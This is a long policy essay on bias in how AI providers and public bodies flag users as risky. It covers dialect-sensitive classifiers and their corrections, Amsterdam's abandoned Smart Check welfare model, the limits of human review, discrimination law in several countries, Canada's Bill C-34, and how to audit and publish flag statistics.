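A newer technique changes a language model's internal state while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the study that used real tweets, tested this on six models. Researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal states for the dialect and standard versions of 7,000 pairs of texts, then added a small amount of this difference at four of the model's layers. The share of pairs that got the same sentiment label in both versions rose by 4 to 14 percentage points. Light retraining raised it by at most 5 points.

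The best model still gave the two versions different labels in 14% of the pairs, and the experiment covered sentiment, not risk. A model can also become consistent by making the same mistake on both versions, so a provider that tries this should count wrong flags and misses separately.

### Written exceptions, harmless examples and conduct

A provider that uses a language model to apply its policy can correct the instructions instead of the model. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave a model a hate speech policy and ten short rules. A second model had written the rules from 480 labelled posts, recording which mistakes each rule fixed and which it introduced. Within each section of the policy, the first model checked the exceptions, such as friendly banter between peers, before the violations.

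Among non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, the model labelled 40.9% as hate speech with the policy alone and 16.8% with the rules. Across all 500 test posts, the rules fixed 79 errors and caused 37 new ones.

The correction helped some groups more than others. Wrong hate labels disappeared from posts about women, gay people and refugees, but fell only from nine to seven among 11 posts about Jewish people. When a different model wrote the rules, the number of wrongly labelled posts about Black people stayed at 14 of 23.

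On another collection of posts, the original policy had mostly missed hate, so the new rules concentrated on catching it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the rate of wrong hate labels on posts about protected groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5% (from two to five of only 27 posts). During training, the method doesn't penalize increases in this error rate of up to ten percentage points. A provider could set that tolerance to zero, but should still check the error rate for each group before adopting new rules.

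Some classifiers need more harmless examples in their training data. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its small safety classifier sometimes flags harmless prompts because of words like "punish" or "burn it down". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that many artificial training sets contain too few harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For the student furious with his landlord, useful additions would include other people's exaggerated complaints about landlords, written in several dialects.

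The provider should also add real threats with similar wording, or the classifier may learn that angry tenants are always harmless. It should check the labels before adding any examples, because in *GLiGuard* many apparent false positives were prompts about violence or poisoning that the classifier was arguably right to flag.

More examples won't fix a flag whose target is too broad. Meta's revised rule on "shaheed", which checks for signs of violence alongside the word, is a good model for narrowing a target to conduct. Sabadin and colleagues argue that acts such as demanding money or isolating someone are easier to recognise across languages than particular words.

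They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that reducing wrong flags may mean more surveillance. For example, a request not to tell your mum about a chat is alarming from an adult stranger but harmless from a brother planning a surprise. A system can tell the two apart only if it knows who is speaking and reads more of the conversation.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried several of these corrections on Smart Check, its welfare model. The city knew what could go wrong from an earlier national scandal. Officials had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, after an algorithm helped pick out suspects. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

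Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019 to replace caseworkers' first look at welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Applicants under investigation could have to hand over bank records or receive an unannounced home visit.

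The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and it used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and past benefits. But it learned from 3,400 earlier investigations, which reflected the caseworkers' habits. More than half of these cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

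The consultancy Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that the algorithm was out of proportion to the problem because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

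The city first ran the model on recent applications. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. As a share of each group's applicants, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than people with it. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Nationality affected the results even though it had been left out of the model.

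Amsterdam also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more to those whose cases hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data. On the old applications, this nearly closed the gap, and the model also seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city didn't try to correct the bias against men.

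Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, objected that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly. Correcting the model for migrant women might then leave out those in certain postcodes.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time the results had consequences. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed a closer look.

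Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low because justified investigations were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

Chance may have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. According to Lighthouse, the model had also fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

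The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city gave up the project entirely in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

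Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". De Zwart thinks the city shouldn't have tried to predict people's behaviour, and suggests an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly argues for dealing with the causes of discrimination instead of optimising an algorithm afterwards.

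The city was right to stop a model that was neither fairer nor more effective than the caseworkers it replaced. But stopping it still left applicants exposed to the caseworkers' mistakes. A provider in the same position should run a corrected classifier on live traffic without acting on its flags, and keep the old process running alongside it for comparison.

### What human reviewers add

Human reviewers can recognise a joke, a quotation or a school assignment that software has wrongly flagged as a threat. But they can remove most wrong flags and still widen the gap between groups.

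Suppose reviewers correctly dismiss 90% of the 9,000 false flags in group A, but only 80% of the 2,000 in group B because they don't know B's dialect. Review then reduces the total from 11,000 false flags to 1,300, with 900 in A and 400 in B. But a harmless member of B is now four times as likely as one of A to have a false flag after review, up from twice as likely before review. To close the gap, reviewers would have to dismiss 95% of the false flags in B, so they would need to judge B's messages more accurately than A's.

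Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes an inspection of how British police use face searches. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. Others checked too little before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. The inspectors noted that the software still wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, so careless checking harms them most.

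Amsterdam had planned for this problem. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also get training in how to use the model's advice. These steps may well prevent a wrong rejection, but the second employee has already investigated the applicant by the time the third looks at the case.

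A reviewer at an AI provider should therefore read the conversation and record a judgment before seeing the risk score. Flags on messages written in a dialect should go to reviewers who know that dialect. This needn't be expensive, since reviewing all 2,009 flags in group B at ten minutes each would take about 335 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's work. These reviewers will have biases too, so their decisions need the same blind second reviews as everyone else's.

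### Whether corrections weaken protection

Safety staff may object that any correction that removes flags will eventually miss a dangerous person. The cost table partly supports this objection. A stricter threshold for B alone leaves two true cases undetected in B instead of one, and if the additional person missed attacks someone, the victim may well be a relative or neighbour who also belongs to B. With a self-harm flag, the person endangered by a missed case is always a member of the group the correction was meant to help. Sabadin and colleagues similarly note that lowering a system's sensitivity to a dialect also reduces protection for its speakers.

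This is a good argument against relying on thresholds, but a weaker one against better labels or narrower targets. Stopping a classifier from reacting to a harmless idiom needn't make it miss anybody. False flags also take up time that reviewers could spend finding real cases. If a correction removes 1,000 false flags in B, reviewers can instead read 1,000 accounts from just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely to be.

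If a provider can't reduce wrong flags without missing more true cases, it should consider a milder response to flags before it accepts the extra misses. If it replaces automatic bans with a quick human review, the system still catches 90 of the 100 true cases, and harmless users keep their accounts. Dangerous users also keep access until somebody reads their case, so explicit threats with a time and place need a faster queue, regardless of who wrote them.

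### When to suspend, limit or keep a flag

A provider should decide in advance which results will make it suspend a flag, so that it doesn't have to argue about the standard after a bad test. While a flag is suspended, the system should keep scoring conversations in the background, but the scores should have no consequences for anyone. A provider should suspend a flag if it works no better than a simpler method, or if it triggers a severe action automatically and tests show that it reacts to a protected trait or a proxy for one. If human review can replace the automatic action straight away, the provider can limit the flag instead.

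Limiting a flag makes sense when it catches dangerous people but treats one group worse. This is true of the flag in the main example, since its false positive rate is twice as high for group B, but suspending it would mean missing all 100 true cases instead of ten. Until the provider has fixed the dialect error, the flag should lead only to human review, and any ban or police referral should need approval from a second reviewer who knows the dialect. To keep the limit from becoming permanent, the provider should set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, and suspend the flag if the gap in false positive rates hasn't shrunk by then.

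A provider can keep a flag if the ratio between groups is within its tolerance, such as 0.8 to 1.25, and enough cases support that result, or if evidence independent of its own flags shows that different base rates explain the gap. A self-harm flag that only displays a helpline number should normally stay on even if it misses more people in one group, because switching it off would take help away from the people it does find. The provider should try to reduce the misses while the flag keeps running.

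Before lifting a limit, the provider should test for both wrong flags and misses, using messages it did not use to make the correction. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 test messages per dialect will reveal a dialect with a 20% error rate four times out of five. Revealing one with a 15% error rate takes about 800. With ten dialects and 100 messages each, the best and worst results will differ by about nine percentage points on average even if the system treats all ten equally. A provider that keeps correcting whichever dialect has the worst result may therefore be responding to chance differences.

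Whatever replaces a suspended flag should go through the same tests. If reviewers pick out suspicious accounts themselves, or act only on complaints from other users, they may flag a different group too often.

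## Meeting the law and reporting the results

Suppose a provider flags 0.2% of its Muslim users and 0.1% of its other users for extremism, and anyone flagged loses access until a reviewer has read the case. Whether the provider has broken the law depends on what causes the gap and where the users live.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means applying the same rule to everybody without a good enough reason when the rule puts a group that shares a protected trait at a particular disadvantage.

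If the provider's software infers each user's religion and raises the risk scores of Muslims, that is direct discrimination, and British law allows almost no defence, whatever the provider's motives. If the software instead raises the score of anyone who uses a certain phrase of mourning, and Muslims use the phrase more than others do, the discrimination is indirect and the provider can try to justify it. Preventing attacks is plainly a legitimate aim, so the provider would need to show that the flag is a proportionate way to pursue it. That would be hard if its audit had found a way to catch the same dangerous people while wrongly flagging fewer Muslims, and the provider hadn't used it.

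Some proxies are so close to a trait that courts treat them as the trait itself. A British council offered free swimming to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, got in free. In 1990 the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination. Courts might take the same view of a feature that only Muslims have, but most features a classifier learns are less closely tied to a protected trait.

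When flags are rare, the size of the disadvantage depends heavily on how a court measures it. American regulators have a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If success means not being flagged, 99.8% of Muslims and 99.9% of other users succeed. The ratio is 0.999, so the flag passes easily, although a Muslim user is twice as likely to lose access.

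### Britain and the EU

The Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a paid or free service to the public, and it protects race and religion. It should therefore cover people who use a chatbot in Britain, though how far it reaches decisions that staff make in California is less settled.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged an exam they had to pass for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court ruled that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap. A flagged user could therefore rely on an audit that shows a gap even if nobody has found the feature that causes it.

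Proof that base rates differ wouldn't make a rule that adds points for being Muslim lawful. British immigration officers at Prague airport had questioned Roma travellers more suspiciously than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. In 2004 the House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, even if the generalisation was accurate.

EU-wide law is narrower. A directive from 2000 bans ethnic discrimination in services, but the equivalent rules on religion cover only employment. A 2008 proposal to extend them never got the unanimous support it needed. Some countries go further. Germany's equality law, for example, covers religion in everyday consumer contracts.

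A user may not have to belong to a protected group to claim discrimination. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up, saying that people tampered with them. Elsewhere it hung them at about 1.7 metres. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that she could claim ethnic discrimination because the practice harmed her along with her Roma neighbours. By the same reasoning, the student who pasted in a sermon might have a claim in a country that bans religious discrimination in services, whether or not he is Muslim.

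British police who act on a provider's referrals have duties of their own. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for racial and sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police.

### The United States

Federal law gives the same user much less protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans religious discrimination in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. When a Muslim subscriber sued America Online over anti-Muslim abuse in its chat rooms, a federal court ruled in 2003 that a chat room isn't such a place. An older law, Section 1981, protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, and the Supreme Court has held that this includes people of Arab ancestry. But it doesn't cover religion, and claimants have to prove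 that the discrimination was intentional.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims, because an executive order can't repeal a law that Congress passed. The changes probably matter little for chatbot users, since federal disparate impact law hardly covered them before.

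State law may matter more than federal law. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bans religious and ethnic discrimination by all businesses, with damages of at least $4,000 per violation, but users generally have to prove intent there too. In December 2025, New Jersey moved in the opposite direction from the federal government and adopted rules confirming that its civil rights law allows disparate impact claims. Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over moderation, might block some state claims, though whether it applies to chatbots is contested.

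Some American companies fear that an audit will create evidence of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in 1979, in a case about jobs for veterans, that intent means adopting a rule because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Knowing about a gap between groups therefore doesn't prove intent, although a jury would think poorly of a company that found one and hid it.

### Whether groups can have separate thresholds

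A provider could halve the wrong flags on Muslims by giving them a higher threshold than everyone else. In Britain, a Christian flagged at a score that would not have flagged a Muslim could then claim direct discrimination. The Equality Act permits proportionate "positive action" to overcome a group's disadvantage, but it is doubtful that this covers risk scores. Statistical accuracy may not justify different thresholds either. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate data.

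Setting different thresholds for different groups is also legally risky in the United States. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race, religion or sex in employment tests. That ban doesn't apply to chatbots, but a white user could bring a Section 1981 claim against a provider that sets thresholds by race.

A separate threshold for each language is legally much safer, because it depends on the message and applies to anyone who writes in that language. If it makes the system about equally accurate across languages, the provider also has a good justification for it. Setting thresholds by dialect is riskier because dialect is closely tied to ethnicity. Retraining the classifier with better labels avoids the problem, since the system applies the same rule to every user without needing data on anyone's group.

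### Automated decisions, reasons and appeals

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A ten-minute pause in access may not count as serious, but a permanent ban could for someone who uses the chatbot for work every day. A company may make decisions with such effects by software alone only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the user has given explicit consent. Users can then normally contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data such as religion.

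A company is still subject to the rule on automated decisions if its human reviewer approves everything. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same could be true of a risk score that reviewers nearly always follow, so a provider should record how often they overrule it.

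The court added in 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. Britain loosened its version of the rules the same year, but kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account, and to say whether software made the decision. Online platforms must also let users appeal, and software alone can't decide the appeal. But the act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. A chatbot company might have to give users reasons but not an appeal. OpenAI publishes reports under the act, though how much of a chatbot the act covers is disputed.

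Hosting companies must also alert the authorities when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Some reports to the police that are voluntary elsewhere may therefore be compulsory in the EU. The act doesn't require companies to search for such information.

The largest platforms also have to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language of the member states. An AI provider could publish the same figures, but should add other widely used languages. Arabic isn't one of the official languages, so the required figures alone wouldn't show the gap that the review of Meta's moderation found.

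### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality assessments to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

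A flag on a written threat is probably outside the ban, because it is based on something the user did. A score built from a user's login region, language and interest in sermons is much closer to the banned practice. But the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a provider could argue that one alarming sentence from the user takes the system outside the ban, even if the score came mostly from the profile.

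The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban focus on law enforcement. They also apply the ban to private companies that act on behalf of the police or must assess the risk of crime to meet a legal duty, as banks do for money laundering. The ban generally doesn't cover a company that screens customers to protect its own business if predicting crime is only incidental. A chatbot provider that scans for future attackers doesn't fit either description neatly, because predicting violence is the purpose of the scan but no law requires the scan. If a government made such scanning compulsory, the ban would apply more clearly.

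### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would regulate both self-harm and violence flags. The government introduced it in June 2026, and it is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

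*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would require a large chatbot service to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service would then have to direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user reach a human being. This duty doesn't mention language, but a helpline with no Punjabi speakers probably wouldn't suit a user who speaks only Punjabi.

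The bill has no separate standard for how serious the statement must be. The student's remark about burning down the landlord's building could be enough to stop his chat. If the software misreads a dialect, it would needlessly interrupt the dialect's speakers more often. If it fails to recognise their despair, it would not refer them to a helpline.

The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a low bar, because it takes only a suspicion of a risk and, unlike OpenAI's test, doesn't require the danger to be imminent. But a guideline is weaker than a duty to notify.

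Each chatbot company would also have to give the Commission a safety plan with its criteria for contacting the police, "if any", as well as the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. That is more than OpenAI or Anthropic discloses now, but it would not show whether notifications more often concern members of one religion or ethnic group.

Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, a critical commentary by a Canadian technology site, quotes a clause in the bill that makes the Commission consider whether a social media company's safety measures are discriminatory. The matching duty for chatbots has no such clause. The Commission would have to take equality rights into account in all its guidelines, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists equality among the rights the bill engages. But copying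 the clause into the chatbot rules would be a simple amendment and would give the Commission a clearer reason to ask for an audit.

Freezenet also objects to a rule that stops social media companies from mentioning a police report when they tell a user what they did about flagged content. Secrecy may protect an investigation, but a user who never learns of a mistaken report can't challenge it. The bill's rules on chatbot flags don't include this ban.

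In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports that members of Parliament defended leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. One said that settling everything would take a 1,500-page bill. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) describes raising his concern about leaving these issues to regulations before the committee.

### What a duty to report would reward

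The case for reporting duties is that a company sometimes has the only warning. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the Canadian bill, defended it in committee by citing the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had banned the shooter but had not reported them. Police can also check things a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a gun.

Minorities have a strong interest in this argument because they are often the targets of attacks. A report that stopped an attack like the one in Christchurch would protect Muslims. A reporting duty with precise criteria could also make reviewers rely less on their own ideas of how a dangerous person sounds.

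The opposing argument is that vague duties and large penalties will push companies to monitor more chats and send false positives to the police. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes this prediction in an Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for offences could reach C$20 million or 5%, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler.

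Neilson thinks the crisis duty will force companies to monitor everything. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says services wouldn't have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. Neilson has the stronger argument. The exemption covers searches for "harmful content", which the bill defines by categories such as incitement to violence, and a user's own suicidal thoughts don't obviously fit any of them. A chatbot also can't interrupt a crisis it hasn't detected. But it has to process each message anyway to answer it, so detecting a crisis needn't mean storing the chat or showing it to a person.

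A company can have a financial incentive to report users who are very unlikely to attack anyone. Suppose it expects a missed attacker to cost it $10 million and a needless report to cost it $100 in staff time. It then saves money by reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. This calculation leaves out the harm a police visit does to the user, because the company doesn't pay for it.

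Banks already work under similar incentives. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. The economist Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed that large fines for failing to report can make banks report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the important cases. A duty to report can also discourage people from speaking openly. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that American laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a reason for caution, though chatbots aren't therapists and the effect may not be the same for them.

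Over-reporting increases the harm to a minority even if the bias itself doesn't grow. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and its harmless members are twice as likely as others to be reported. Of 100 wrong reports, about 18 fall on the group, eight more than its proportional share. Of 1,000, about 182 do, which is 82 more than its share. A law that punishes missed reports should therefore also have consequences for careless ones. Without them, the company's easiest response is to lower its threshold for reporting, which disproportionately harms the group that the software misreads.

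### Choosing who does the audit

| | What the auditor can see | Who learns the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Everything | Managers | They can stop it or ignore it |
| Privileged legal review | Everything | Lawyers and executives | Hard to publish or share with engineers |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The company, and perhaps the public | The company pays and sets the limits |
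| Regulator's inspection | Whatever the law allows it to demand | The regulator, and perhaps the public | Rare, and it may expose chats to the state |

Only an internal team can practically test often, because it knows the system and can rerun matched texts after every update. Its weakness is a lack of independence, as the dispute over Instagram's account rules showed.

Companies often route sensitive reviews through lawyers, because legal privilege can keep legal advice out of court. This lets staff discuss problems frankly, but privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and it can fail. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank had commissioned the report through its lawyers, but the court found that it would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Secrecy can also keep the findings from the engineers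 who could fix the classifier. A provider can ask its lawyers whether a gap is legal without making the measurement secret.

An outside auditor is more credible, but only if it has access to the logs and a contract that guarantees its right to publish. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but that audit checks compliance with the act and doesn't have to compare flags by religion.

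A regulator can demand information that a company would rather hide. Canada's Commission could inspect and investigate companies, according to the government's summary. But it would also write the guidelines on contacting the police, so it might be slow to find that companies were following them too eagerly. Users who fear the state may not want any public body to read their flagged chats. An inspector can usually work with counts and matched texts, and read conversations only when it can't settle a question from the counts.

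### Whether to publish the results

Publishing test results can make companies fix their systems. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* named three companies whose facial analysis software often misclassified darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the software again for *Actionable Auditing*, the error rates for those women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies the first study hadn't tested had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The named companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that publishing the results helped.

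Fear of lawsuits deters companies from publishing gaps in how they flag different groups. After *Essop*, a published gap could give a British user much of the evidence for a claim. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them. Legal protection for companies that publish a gap and fix it by a deadline might encourage more of them to publish, but it shouldn't take away the claims of people who have already lost their accounts.

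The objection that publishing results would help people evade detection is weaker. Someone planning an attack could use a list of keywords or an exact threshold, but would learn almost nothing useful from the fact that reviewers dismiss more flags in Arabic than in English. A provider can publish comparisons like this one while keeping its keywords and thresholds confidential.

Publishing flag rates by group can feed stereotypes. Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies*, showed white voters in California photographs of prisoners and then invited them to sign a petition to soften a harsh sentencing law. More than half signed when 25% of the photographs showed Black men, but only 27% signed when the share was 45%. A headline that Muslims are flagged twice as often could similarly convince some readers that Muslims are twice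 as dangerous. The provider should therefore never publish flag rates without evidence of how many flags were wrong, and should state the cause of any gap in the same sentence as the gap.

### What a public table could contain

The made-up table below covers one year of suspicion flags. It groups users by the language they write in, to avoid guessing anyone's religion or ethnicity.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C | B's rate divided by A's (95% interval) |
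|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | |
| Software flags | 9,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) |
| Flags that reviewers upheld | 900 | 200 | under 10 | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) |
| Upheld flags rejected in a blind review | 10% | 20% | not shown | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.3) |
| Bans | 450 | 100 | under 10 | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 18 | under 10 | under 10 | not shown |
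| Police referrals | 45 | 10 | under 10 | 2.0 (1.0 to 4.0) |

The blind review covers 200 upheld flags from each of the two larger groups. Its row matters most for the problem of stereotypes, because it shows that flags on speakers of B are wrong more often.

Hiding counts under ten protects people in small groups only if nobody can work the counts out. If the provider also published the exact total of 57 police referrals, anyone could subtract the published counts of 45 and 10 and learn that two concerned speakers of C. Rounding the total to 60 prevents this, because the hidden count could then be anything from zero to nine. Totals by country and successive editions of the table need the same care. When a small group's figures stay hidden year after year, the provider can combine several years, or let an outside auditor see the exact numbers and state publicly whether they are concerning.

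Notes under the table should define each risk, state the test for a police referral and give the date of any change to either. If the provider adds figures for religion or ethnicity from a survey of volunteers, the notes should also give the number of respondents. Self-harm flags need a separate table showing the estimated share of at-risk users the system missed in each language, the number of users shown a helpline and the number visited by police.
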